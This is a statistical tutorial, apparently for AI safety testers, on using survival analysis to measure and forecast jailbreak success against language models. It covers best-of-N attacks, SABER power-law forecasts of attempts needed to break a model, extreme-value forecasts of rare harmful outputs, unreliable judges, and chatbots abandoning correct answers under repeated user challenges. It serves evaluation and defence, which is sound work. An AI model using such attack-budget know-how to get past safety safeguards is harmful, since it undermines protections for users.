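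The comparisons within categories are less reliable. On general harm, Llama failed on four of 20 prompts and Qwen on none, and Topol reports a significant difference (p = 0.037), but the log-rank p-value relies on an approximation that needs a fair number of failures. If four failures fell at random among 40 prompts, 20 for each model, all four would belong to the same model about 11% of the time, so an exact version of the test would not find a significant difference. This was also one of nine such comparisons, which makes a chance result below 0.05 more likely. On misinformation, Phi-3 Mini failed on 16 of 20 prompts and the other two models on one and three, a gap large enough to remain convincing despite both problems.

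Bland and Altman list two further limitations. The test gives a p-value but doesn't estimate the size of the difference. It is also unlikely to detect a difference when the curves cross, like those of the imaginary systems A and B, because one group's early excess of failures offsets the other's later excess. A tester should therefore always plot the curves before relying on the test.

### How wide the uncertainty is

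Most software calculates confidence intervals for a Kaplan–Meier curve from Greenwood's formula, which Kaplan and Meier also derive:

variance of S(t) ≈ S(t)² × sum of d / (n × (n − d))

The sum runs over every attempt with a failure. For the ten prompts, Greenwood's method gives a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% interval for S(10) from 0.16 to 0.89. Because three prompts were lost early, the estimate is only about as precise as one from seven prompts with complete records. The interval is also somewhat too narrow, because Greenwood's method understates the variance, according to *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials*.

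Safety claims usually depend on the right-hand end of the curve, where few prompts remain and the problem is worst. Fay (2013), in *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, warns that the lower limits from earlier methods can be badly wrong there when failures are few. Fay's method reduces to the exact binomial interval when no run has stopped early.

Greenwood's formula can't measure uncertainty when no run fails, because every d is zero, which makes the variance zero and the interval 1.00 to 1.00. Topol calls Qwen "completely resistant" to the general-harm prompts because none of the 20 produced a failure, but the exact calculation supports a weaker claim. If a share p of all such prompts would fail within ten attempts, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones all survive is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound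 on the failure rate is about 14%. The antimalarial paper recommends the two-sided version for trials without failures, which gives an upper bound of 17%. Repeating the same 20 prompts more often would not lower either bound by much, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

Each of these intervals applies to only one point on the curve. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* simulated 1,000 studies with 200 cases each and drew 95% limits at every point. The true curve stayed inside the limits everywhere in only 38.8% of the studies. A developer claiming a certain level of robustness at attempt 10 can use the limits for that attempt, but a claim about the whole curve requires wider, simultaneous bands.

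### Why the observation stopped

Everything so far assumes that stopping a run reveals nothing about how soon it would have failed. Whether this is true depends on what ended the run.

Censoring is fixed when the tester sets the limit in advance, as with Topol's limit of ten attempts for every prompt. A common limit can't depend on the results for any one prompt, so it rules out informative censoring, which Topol lists as a possible limitation of the study in case the number of attempts was related to a prompt's difficulty.

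Censoring is random when runs end at unplanned and varying points. It doesn't bias the survival curve if the cause is unrelated to the run. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* gives equipment error as an example, which in AI testing would be a server crash or a lost connection. But a crash caused by an unusually long reply is related to the run, so it could bias the curve.

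A token budget causes fixed censoring if time is measured in tokens and every prompt has the same budget. If time is measured in attempts, the censoring can be informative, because the budget runs out after fewer attempts on prompts that draw long replies. Refusals are often short and half-helpful answers long, so the budget may remove the prompts on which the model is closest to failing. The model is then less likely to fail on the remaining prompts than on the full set, and the Kaplan–Meier curve is too high.

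A tester who gives up on hard targets creates the opposite bias. The abandoned prompts are the most robust ones, so the risk set is left with weaker ones and the estimated curve is too low. AI attackers also give up, as *Reveree* (2026) shows for agents that try to work out how compiled programs function. Of 852 unsolved runs, 50% ran out of budget and 25% ended because the agent gave up. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave up in 98% of its failures. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge solved 14% of one agent's earlier failures, and making Codex persist solved 10% to 15% of the challenges on which it had given up. Some of these might have succeeded on any second try, but the results still show that an unsolved run does not prove that a challenge is unsolvable.

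Account bans are harder to classify. If a provider bans the attackers who are making progress, those who remain are less skilled, and the curve overstates how long the model would resist without bans. If it mostly bans clumsy attackers whose messages are easy to spot, the curve understates that time. For estimating how often attackers succeed against the deployed system, including its bans, a ban is a competing event rather than censoring.

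Comparisons between models are least reliable when censoring affects the models unequally, as Bland and Altman warn. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in several languages, weaker models hit the step limit more often, and this accounted for 43% of failures for the small EuroLLM-9B. If a tester timed the first wrong edit and treated runs that hit the limit as censored, the weakest models would have the most censoring, and the censored runs would be ones that were already going badly.

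### What weighting and bounds can repair

An analyst cannot detect informative censoring from the survival data alone and needs further information about the runs. Kaplan and Meier point out that if the analyst knows only when each run ended and whether it ended in failure, a model in which failures and stops are independent can always fit the data, and so can many models in which they are dependent. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises looking first for whatever predicts early loss, and then checking whether it also predicts the event.

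Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting uses that information to estimate each run's probability of remaining under observation, then weights the runs that do remain by one divided by that probability. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths, gives an example of 100 hospital patients, 80 of whom go home before day 30, so each of the 20 who remain gets a weight of five. But equal weights do not remove the bias, because the patients who went home were presumably healthier. In the example with ten prompts, four of the seven prompts that survived attempt 2 were still under test at attempt 5, so equal weights of 7/4 give 0.525, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

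The weights have to reflect the reason for stopping. Suppose the model had flatly refused four of those seven prompts and given hedged, partial answers to the other three. The tester got bored and abandoned three of the flat refusals but none of the hedged prompts. One hedged prompt failed at attempt 5, and the other prompts still under test survived to attempt 10. The remaining flat refusal represents all four, so it has a weight of 4, and each hedged prompt has a weight of 1. The estimate becomes (4 + 2)/10, or 0.60. The unweighted figure of 0.525 was too low because it treated the abandoned prompts as typical of the rest.

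This weighted estimate is fragile because one prompt now stands for four. If that prompt had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.20. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* warns of such extreme weights and lists the method's assumptions. Every kind of run must have some chance of continuing, so weighting would be useless if the tester had abandoned all four flat refusals. The analyst must also have recorded everything that affects both stopping and failing. If a tester quits on an unrecorded hunch that a prompt is hopeless, the analyst has no data from which to calculate a weight.

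Sensitivity bounds require fewer assumptions. The analyst calculates the curve once as if every abandoned run had failed and once as if all had survived to the limit. For the ten prompts, S(10) is then between 0.30 and 0.60. If the analyst can tell from the server logs that the stop after attempt 4 was a crash unrelated to the prompt, only the other two abandoned runs need to be treated this way, and the range narrows to between 0.35 and 0.58. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* extends this idea to cases where the analyst can only guess what share of the missing outcomes is informative. The bounds are widest, and the conclusion safest, when the analyst assumes that all of the missing outcomes might be informative.

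A difference can be statistically significant under one bound and not under the other. Under the usual assumption, *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* found no significant difference in survival between patients who responded to pain treatment and those who did not (p = 0.13). Assuming that everyone lost to follow-up had survived raised the p-value to 0.21. Assuming that they had all died on the day of last contact lowered it to 0.026, below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

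Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part IV*, note that such best-case and worst-case analyses work best when few cases are in doubt, which is also when the possible bias is small. With many doubtful cases, the bounds become too wide to be useful. Clark and colleagues consider avoiding unnecessary losses by far the best solution. This is easier for AI testers than for doctors, whose patients may move away or withdraw consent. Testers can set the limit before the test starts and log the reason for every early stop. If money runs short, they can choose at random which prompts to continue, so that stopping does not depend on how close a prompt was to failing.

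## Comparing systems and explaining why some fail sooner

A log-rank test can show that two systems probably differ, but not by how much or why. For that, analysts use regression models, which relate survival to covariates (measured factors such as prompt length or the AI model that answers the prompt).

### Hazard ratios and Cox regression

A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If the ratio is 2, a prompt that has not yet failed is twice as likely to fail at the next moment as one in the comparison group. This doesn't mean that twice as many prompts will fail in the end. If the ratio stays the same throughout, then on a continuous clock

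S₁(t) = S₀(t)^HR

With a hazard ratio of 2, 19% of the first group has failed by the time 10% of the comparison group has, and 75% has failed by the time 50% of the comparison group has.

The regression model that Cox proposed in 1972 has the form

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which applies when every covariate is zero, and exp(β₁) is the hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in x₁. To estimate the coefficients, the analyst compares each case that fails with all the cases still at risk at that point. If three prompts are at risk and one has twice the hazard of each of the others, its chance of being the one that fails is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or one half. The analyst chooses the coefficients that make the observed failures most probable overall. The baseline hazard cancels out of each of these fractions, so the analyst does not have to specify its shape.

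Proportional hazards models assume that each covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at the first attempt as at the hundredth. Under this assumption, two groups' survival curves cannot cross.

When time is measured in attempts or steps, hazards are probabilities, and doubling one can give an impossible value above 1. Analysts therefore often model the odds of failure at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a discrete-time regression to 84,540 runs from eight model families. The experimenters varied whether the agent's choices were public, what pressures its persona was under and how it deliberated. Agents that claimed their reward early tended to give impulsive reasons, while those that claimed it later cited fatigue or weighed costs and benefits. A factor that mainly affects impulsive claims could therefore have a large effect at step 2 and almost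 none at step 18, which would violate the proportional hazards assumption.

### Accelerated failure time models and survival forests

An accelerated failure time (AFT) model describes a covariate's effect on the time itself:

ln T = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + σε

The random term ε determines the distribution of failure times, and σ sets its spread. A one-unit increase in x₁ multiplies the failure time by exp(β₁), the acceleration factor. A factor of 0.5 halves the median and every other percentile. The analyst has to choose a distribution, such as the Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic, and assume that the covariate multiplies every percentile by the same factor, which means the survival curves still can't cross.

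The Weibull version is also a proportional-hazards model. A fixed covariate with acceleration factor AF has a constant hazard ratio of AF^(−k), where k is the Weibull shape. With a shape of 1.5, halving survival time multiplies the hazard by 2.83. Switching from Cox regression to a Weibull AFT model therefore doesn't remove the proportional-hazards assumption for an analyst who doubts it. The log-normal and log-logistic versions drop the assumption.

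Random survival forests avoid both assumptions. They grow hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and split the cases where a log-rank score shows the largest difference in survival. Each final branch has its own cumulative hazard, and the forest averages these across trees. The resulting curves can cross, but a forest gives no coefficient for each covariate and no basis for predictions beyond the observed times.

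### Nine chatbots under repeated challenge

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025; ICLR 2026) applied all three approaches to 36,951 conversation turns from nine language models. Its 700 questions come from a benchmark introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). After a model answers correctly, the user challenges the answer up to eight times, sometimes mildly ("Are you sure?") and sometimes by being rude, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong answer. The event is the model's first wrong answer, time is measured in challenges, and conversations that stay correct through the eighth challenge are censored there.

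Li and colleagues wanted to know whether changes of subject or tone make failure more likely. They turned each prompt into a vector, e, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and measured the drift between consecutive prompts as

D_p2p(t) = 1 − cos(e_(t−1), e_t)

A second measure compares the current prompt with the average of all earlier ones. Cumulative drift is the running total:

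D_cum(t) = D_p2p(2) + D_p2p(3) + … + D_p2p(t)

The models also included prompt length, subject, difficulty and which chatbot was used. Li and colleagues fitted the models to 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

The models were evaluated on two measures. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the one with the higher predicted risk fails first, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The Weibull and log-logistic AFT models reached 0.874, the basic Cox model 0.861 and the forest 0.845. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

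| Model | Brier score, round 4 | Brier score, round 8 | Average over rounds | Hazard ratio, high-risk to low-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.366 | 0.446 | 0.344 | 2.34 |
| Cox with interactions | 0.366 | 0.445 | 0.343 | 2.67 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.267 | 0.027 | 0.180 | 2.12 |
| Log-normal AFT | 0.265 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 1.98 |
| Log-logistic AFT | 0.266 | 0.062 | 0.187 | 2.23 |
| Random survival forest | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.190 | 1.87 |

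The interaction terms allow drift to affect each chatbot differently. Adding them to the Weibull AFT model gave the best average score, 0.175.

The Cox models ranked conversations well, but their predicted probabilities were poor, scoring worse than a constant prediction of 50% from round 3 onward. The AFT models' score of 0.000 at round 8 is suspicious because it means their predictions were almost perfect. Of the 140 held-out test conversations, 52 were still consistent after that round, and it is implausible that any of these models could identify them without error. The scoring may have left out these survivors or counted them as failures. In either case, a model could score perfectly by predicting that every conversation fails by round 8. The middle rounds allow a safer comparison, and there the AFT models and the forest do no better than a constant 50%.

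The hazard ratios in the last column compare conversations classed as high-risk with those classed as low-risk, not one chatbot with another. Median survival was 4.1 to 4.6 rounds in the high-risk groups and about eight rounds or more in the low-risk groups. Under proportional hazards, a ratio of 1.87 would mean that 27% of high-risk conversations are still surviving when half of the low-risk ones have failed. With a ratio of 2.67, it would be 16%.

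Li and colleagues also turned the Weibull model into a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two rounds, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), and raises an alert when the estimate is high. Of the 140 conversations, 88 failed, and the monitor gave advance warning in 76% of them. It raised alerts in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. About 87% of the conversations with alerts therefore went on to fail, compared with 63% overall. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of the failures and raised alerts in 32% of the conversations that did not fail. The monitor's median warning came two rounds ahead, although the abstract describes the warnings as coming "several turns" ahead.

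### Why cumulative drift can look protective

According to Li and colleagues, chatbots are more likely to fail when drift from one prompt to the next is large, and less likely to fail as drift accumulates. For GPT-4o, greater prompt-to-prompt drift had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 and an acceleration factor of about 0.15. For cumulative drift, the hazard ratios were below 1, and the acceleration factors ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 across chatbots. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt as a conversation continues.

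A covariate that grows only while a conversation survives can produce such a result by itself. Suppose every new prompt adds 0.5 to cumulative drift and every round has a 20% hazard, whatever the drift. A conversation that fails at round 2 ends with a total of 0.5, and one that lasts eight rounds ends with 3.5. Conversations with higher totals therefore last longer, even though drift has no effect on failure.

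Immortal-time bias can arise when subjects must survive long enough to enter one of the groups being compared. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain it with a study of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. A scientist has to stay alive until the award to count as a winner, so the years between discovery and award are "immortal" for winners but not for the comparison group. Evans, Pike and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Analytical challenges in estimating the effect of exposures*, which examined whether moves between wards affected survival in 1,676 hospital patients with bloodstream infections. A patient who died on day 3 could have moved at most three times, while patients who lived longer had more chances to move.

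The usual remedy is a time-varying covariate. Evans and colleagues gave each patient one row of data per day and counted only the moves up to that day. In the imaginary example, every conversation that reaches round 5 has a cumulative drift of 2.0 by then. The ones that fail in that round have the same drift as the others, so the false effect disappears.

The Cox model in *Time-To-Inconsistency* uses time-varying covariates, so as written it avoids this basic form of the bias. The AFT models use a single set of values for each conversation, so they don't update drift from round to round. If cumulative drift is counted only up to the first wrong answer, it grows with survival and the bias returns. If it is counted over all eight rounds, which is possible because conversations in the benchmark continue after an error, it includes prompts that came after the failure. *Common mistakes in biostatistics*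 warns against classifying cases by future data in either way. Li and colleagues cite the AFT result as evidence that the protective effect is not a statistical artifact, but it can't serve as an independent check. The monitor may have the same problem, since a live system would know only the drift so far.

Even the time-varying result does not establish that chatbots adapt, because the conversations that survive several large jumps may be those in which the chatbot was most confident in its answer. Yang and colleagues point out that coding exposure as time-varying does not remove such differences between survivors and non-survivors. Li and colleagues include a frailty term in their basic Cox model to allow for unobserved differences, though how well it does so depends on further assumptions.

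The types of challenge used may also explain the drift effect. All conversations draw on the same eight types, so the drift between two prompts depends largely on which challenges they are. *Firm or Fickle?* describes an experiment that uses each challenge once, in random order. If the survival data come from that experiment, a conversation that has already passed the most disruptive challenges has only milder ones left. The listed covariates don't include challenge type, and adding it would show how much of the "drift" effect comes from particular messages.

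*Time-To-Inconsistency* also appears to contradict itself. It calls cumulative drift protective, but describes the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. Both statements appear in the latest version, from February 2026, so the second does not correct the first.

The two statements can be compatible, because the Cox model already accounts for the latest jump, so its coefficient for cumulative drift reflects the earlier ones. Suppose the hazard ratio per unit is 4 for the latest jump and 0.8 for cumulative drift. At round 3, a conversation with jumps of 0.8 has a cumulative drift of 1.6, and one with jumps of 0.4 has a cumulative drift of 0.8. The conversation with larger jumps has a hazard 4^0.4 × 0.8^0.8, or about 1.46, times as high, even though cumulative drift has a "protective" coefficient. Alternatively, the text may misdescribe the groups. The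 reported medians differ from one statistical model to the next, as they would if the conversations had been grouped each time by that model's predicted risk. In either case, a developer should not try to make a chatbot safer by letting drift accumulate.

### When the curves cross

Analysts can check the proportional hazards assumption by plotting ln(−ln S(t)) for each group. If the assumption holds, the vertical gap between the curves is constant and equals the logarithm of the hazard ratio. A formal test uses Schoenfeld residuals. At each failure, the residual is the covariate value of the case that failed minus the average the model expects from the cases at risk. If these residuals rise or fall over time, the covariate's effect is changing.

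In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, the test of proportional hazards found that the effect of drift between consecutive prompts changed over time (p = 0.032 in the basic Cox model and 0.021 in the one with interactions). For cumulative drift, the p-values were 0.156 and 0.089. Li and colleagues conclude that the assumption holds there, but a non-significant result shows only that the test did not detect a violation. They base their main conclusions on AFT models because these do not require proportional hazards, but they selected the Weibull version, which does imply proportional hazards for fixed covariates.

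If an effect changes over time, researchers can estimate it separately for different periods. Evans and colleagues found that delay in giving patients a suitable drug was strongly associated with death in the first week, but not significantly associated with death later. They caution against reading such hazard ratios as causal effects, because the later periods include only patients who survived the earlier ones, and the surviving groups may no longer be comparable.

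The imaginary systems A and B show how misleading a single hazard ratio can be. A's hazard is about 9.5 times B's at the first attempt and zero at every later one. Cox regression would give a hazard ratio for A relative to B of about 1.0 if the test stopped after ten attempts, and about 0.11 if it stopped after a hundred. The systems would look equally safe in the shorter test and A would look far safer in the longer one, but neither ratio is correct for any attempt.

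The restricted mean survival time, the average number of attempts survived up to a limit L, does not require proportional hazards. It can be calculated as

RMST(L) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1)

For A, with a limit of 10, it is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1.

| Limit on attempts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 62 |

B has the higher restricted mean over ten attempts, and A has the higher one over a hundred. The ranking changes at about 20 attempts, after the curves cross, because B's early lead takes time to disappear. The restricted mean is in plain units, such as attempts or rounds, and uses only the observed part of the curve. In the 140 conversations from the monitoring test, for example, it was about 6.6 rounds out of a possible eight. But it depends on the limit, so a developer who chose the limit after seeing the results could make either A or B look better.

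A single hazard ratio is reasonable when the gap on the log plot is roughly constant and the claim covers only the range of attempts tested. If the curves cross or the ratio clearly changes, the tester should publish the whole curves with the number of cases still at risk. The tester can also report restricted means, with limits chosen in advance to match the number of attempts real attackers are likely to make. If nobody knows that number, comparing the systems at any single limit can't settle which is safer.

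## Differences between prompts and forecasts for larger attack budgets

Attackers can often make far more attempts than testers, so a developer may want to use a test with a hundred attempts per prompt to forecast the results of an attacker who makes a thousand. The forecast depends on how much the prompts differ from one another, because those differences change the hazard as attempts go on.

### Why the hazard falls when no prompt gets safer

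Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. On each attempt, the model fails with probability 0.5 on half of them and 0.01 on the other half. Even though these probabilities stay constant, the expected failure rate among prompts that haven't yet failed falls with each attempt, because the prompts with the higher probability tend to fail first.

| Attempt | Weak prompts left | Strong prompts left | Expected failures | Pooled hazard |
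|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 255 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 250 | 495 | 130 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 125 | 490 | 67 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 31 | 480 | 20 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 1 | 457 | 5 | 0.011 |

The pooled hazard, which is the hazard for all the remaining prompts taken together, falls because the weak prompts fail early. By attempt 5, they make up only 6% of the prompts that remain. A tester who assumed the hazard stayed at its first-attempt value of 0.255 would expect 5% of the prompts to survive ten attempts, but 45% do.

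James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard introduced the term frailty in 1979 for unmeasured differences of this kind in people's risk of dying. Ignoring frailty makes people seem to age more slowly than they do, because the frailest die first and leave a healthier group behind.

If every prompt has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard can fall or stay level but never rise. Differences between prompts are therefore enough to explain the fall in Phi-3 Mini's hazard, which Topol read as a window of vulnerability. To look for a real window, a tester would have to compare each prompt's hazard within a continuing conversation with its hazard in fresh conversations.

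### From a mixture of prompts to a forecast

Real prompts fall into more than two kinds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a forecasting method called SABER. They give each prompt its own fixed chance of failing per attempt, θ, and assume that θ follows a Beta distribution across prompts. A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, α and β, let it take many shapes. Its mean is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more prompts have a θ close to zero.

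Every attempt that a prompt survives is evidence that its θ is low. After n − 1 attempts, the θ of the surviving prompts follows another Beta distribution, with parameters α and β + n − 1. The mean of that distribution is the pooled hazard at attempt n:

h(n) = α / (α + β + n − 1)

For large n this is close to α/n. Adding up α/n over N attempts gives roughly α ln N, and because survival is the exponential of minus the cumulative hazard, S(N) falls roughly as N to the power −α. More precisely,

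S(N) ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The attack success rate at N attempts, ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers at least once in N attempts, or 1 − S(N).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the hazard is 9.1% at the first attempt, 3.0% at the tenth and 0.4% at the hundredth. ASR@1 is therefore 9%, and the power law gives about 73% for ASR@100 and 89% for ASR@1000, compared with 74% and 89% from the exact hazards. If all prompts shared a failure rate of 9.1%, ASR@100 would be over 99.9%.

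In this example, half of the prompts have failed by the 18th attempt, but the mean number of attempts to failure is infinite because α is 1 or less. A few extremely resistant prompts are enough to make the mean meaningless, so mean time to failure is a poor summary for jailbreak tests.

A Beta mixture can also reproduce Topol's results for Phi-3 Mini. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.9, it matches the observed 26 failures among the 60 prompts in the first five attempts and five more in the next five. It also matches the reported median of those failures, attempt 2. Two parameters can easily fit two counts, so the match doesn't prove that θ follows a Beta distribution, but it does show that a change in the model's safeguards isn't needed to explain the data.

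The power law predates SABER. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that −ln(ASR@N) falls roughly as a power of N, and used this to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples. When ASR@N is close to 1, −ln(ASR@N) almost equals S(N), so the two laws agree.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In data on 159 harmful requests, each request's chance of surviving fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over requests followed a power law. They proved that, under mild conditions, an average power law with exponent b requires the density of θ near zero to be proportional to θ^(b−1). The requests that are hardest to break therefore determine the forecast. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which the attack broke every request within the budget. The model had no group of extremely resistant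 requests, so its average survival fell faster than any power law, which is consistent with this explanation.

### How accurate SABER's forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, for 12 combinations in total. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then used SABER to forecast ASR@1000 from a random 100 attempts per request, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data.

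They offer three estimators. The plug-in version puts the fitted α and β into the power law. The anchored version starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 27% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 11% should survive 1,000. The remaining version fits a straight line to the logarithms of the observed curve, as *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* did. The anchored version was usually the most accurate. The fit for α and β also works when requests receive different numbers of attempts, so a tester can keep runs that stopped early for unrelated reasons.

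The anchored forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that extrapolates each request's own observed failure rate. The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as impossible to break. The introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the abstract's figure of 1.66 is correct because it matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table.

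These averages somewhat overstate SABER's accuracy, because the true ASR@1000 was above 97% in half of the combinations, which left little room for error. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate risk. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. That forecast implied that 17.5% of requests would still fail after 1,000 attempts, about one and a half times the actual 11.4%.

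The Beta assumption passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The marginal combination had the largest forecasting error. In the worst-fitting cases, too many requests had a failure rate near 0 or near 1 for a curve with a single smooth hump or slope to fit.

SABER also explains why the ranking of two attacks can depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had the higher ASR@1, but another had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts the success rates were 75% and 93%. The fitted α was 0.16 for the early leader and 0.37 for the attack that overtook it. A low α means that survival declines slowly, because many requests are almost immune to that attack. (One passage by Feng and colleagues says the opposite, that risk grows quickly when α is small, but this contradicts their own formula.)

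A developer can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to forecast the number needed for 95% success. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these is far beyond the 200 attempts in the data, and longer forecasts are much more sensitive to α. If 26.4% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, an attacker needs about 6,400 attempts to reach 95%. With an α of 0.35 the number is about 11,600, and with 0.45 it is about 4,000.

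When the total number of attempts is fixed, it is usually better to test more requests than to make more attempts on each. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. This advice relies on the Beta assumption. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a request that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that never fails, so the shape of the tail has to come from the assumed distribution.

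### Forecasting the most dangerous query

SABER estimates how many requests a persistent attacker will eventually break. A developer may instead worry about one rare failure among a very large number of different queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. They count each new query as one time step.

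For every query in a test set, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behavior, even if it has not yet done so. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory gives some reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

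It follows that −ln p for the most dangerous of n queries shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries triggers the behavior with probability e^(−8), or 0.03%, and the worst of 1,000 with probability e^(−4), or 1.8%. Here −ln p halves from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the probability will be 14% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 37% for the worst of 100,000. Evaluators can therefore forecast a likely failure from a test in which the behavior never occurred.

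The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method that Jones and colleagues used.

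Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability of producing a reply with that keyword would exceed 50%.

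Even if no single query is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. To forecast this total risk, Jones and colleagues combine the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones. With 1,000 test queries, their error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. That is accurate enough for early warning, but not for certifying that a risk is below a precise limit.

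### Repeated draws and unreliable judges

SABER assumes that attempts on the same prompt are independent once θ is fixed. If 100 draws contain only ten different attempts, then with α = 0.4 and β = 4 the measured success rate would be 41% instead of 74%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the median number of distinct responses per request by the number of draws. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in the paper's main experiments.

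Judge errors matter most for the resistant prompts on which long forecasts depend. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests against two small Qwen models and checked a sample of one model's replies by hand. Only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked 97 replies that only this judge had flagged and found only two harmful. The far end of the survival curve therefore mostly reflected the judge's false alarms.

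A judge that answers at random in borderline cases also adds noise. When Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they made the judge deterministic. Their main comparison used very few prompts, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are all harmful answers or include some incoherent replies that the judge wrongly counts as harmful.

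### Prompts that never fail

Under a Beta distribution, every prompt fails eventually. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a share π of prompts can never fail, for instance because a filter always blocks them. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π, but π is hard to estimate from a short test.

The example with α = 0.4 and β = 4 can be compared with a second system in which 20% of the prompts are immune and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.94 and β = 7.33.

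| Attempts per prompt | ASR with no immune prompts | ASR with 20% immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 44% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 80% |

Up to 100 attempts, the two curves differ by at most about five percentage points, a gap that a test with 159 prompts could easily miss. A tester can learn more by continuing with a random sample of the prompts that survived. If none are immune, about 12 of 20 such prompts should fail between attempts 100 and 1,000, compared with only about four in the second system. This takes at most 18,000 further attempts, far fewer than running every prompt to 1,000 would take.

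### Exponents that drift

Biroli questions the power law itself. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a prompt's failure probability roughly follows a normal distribution, which implies fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta distribution does. The survival curve therefore steepens on a logarithmic plot, as if α were rising with N. On the larger Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

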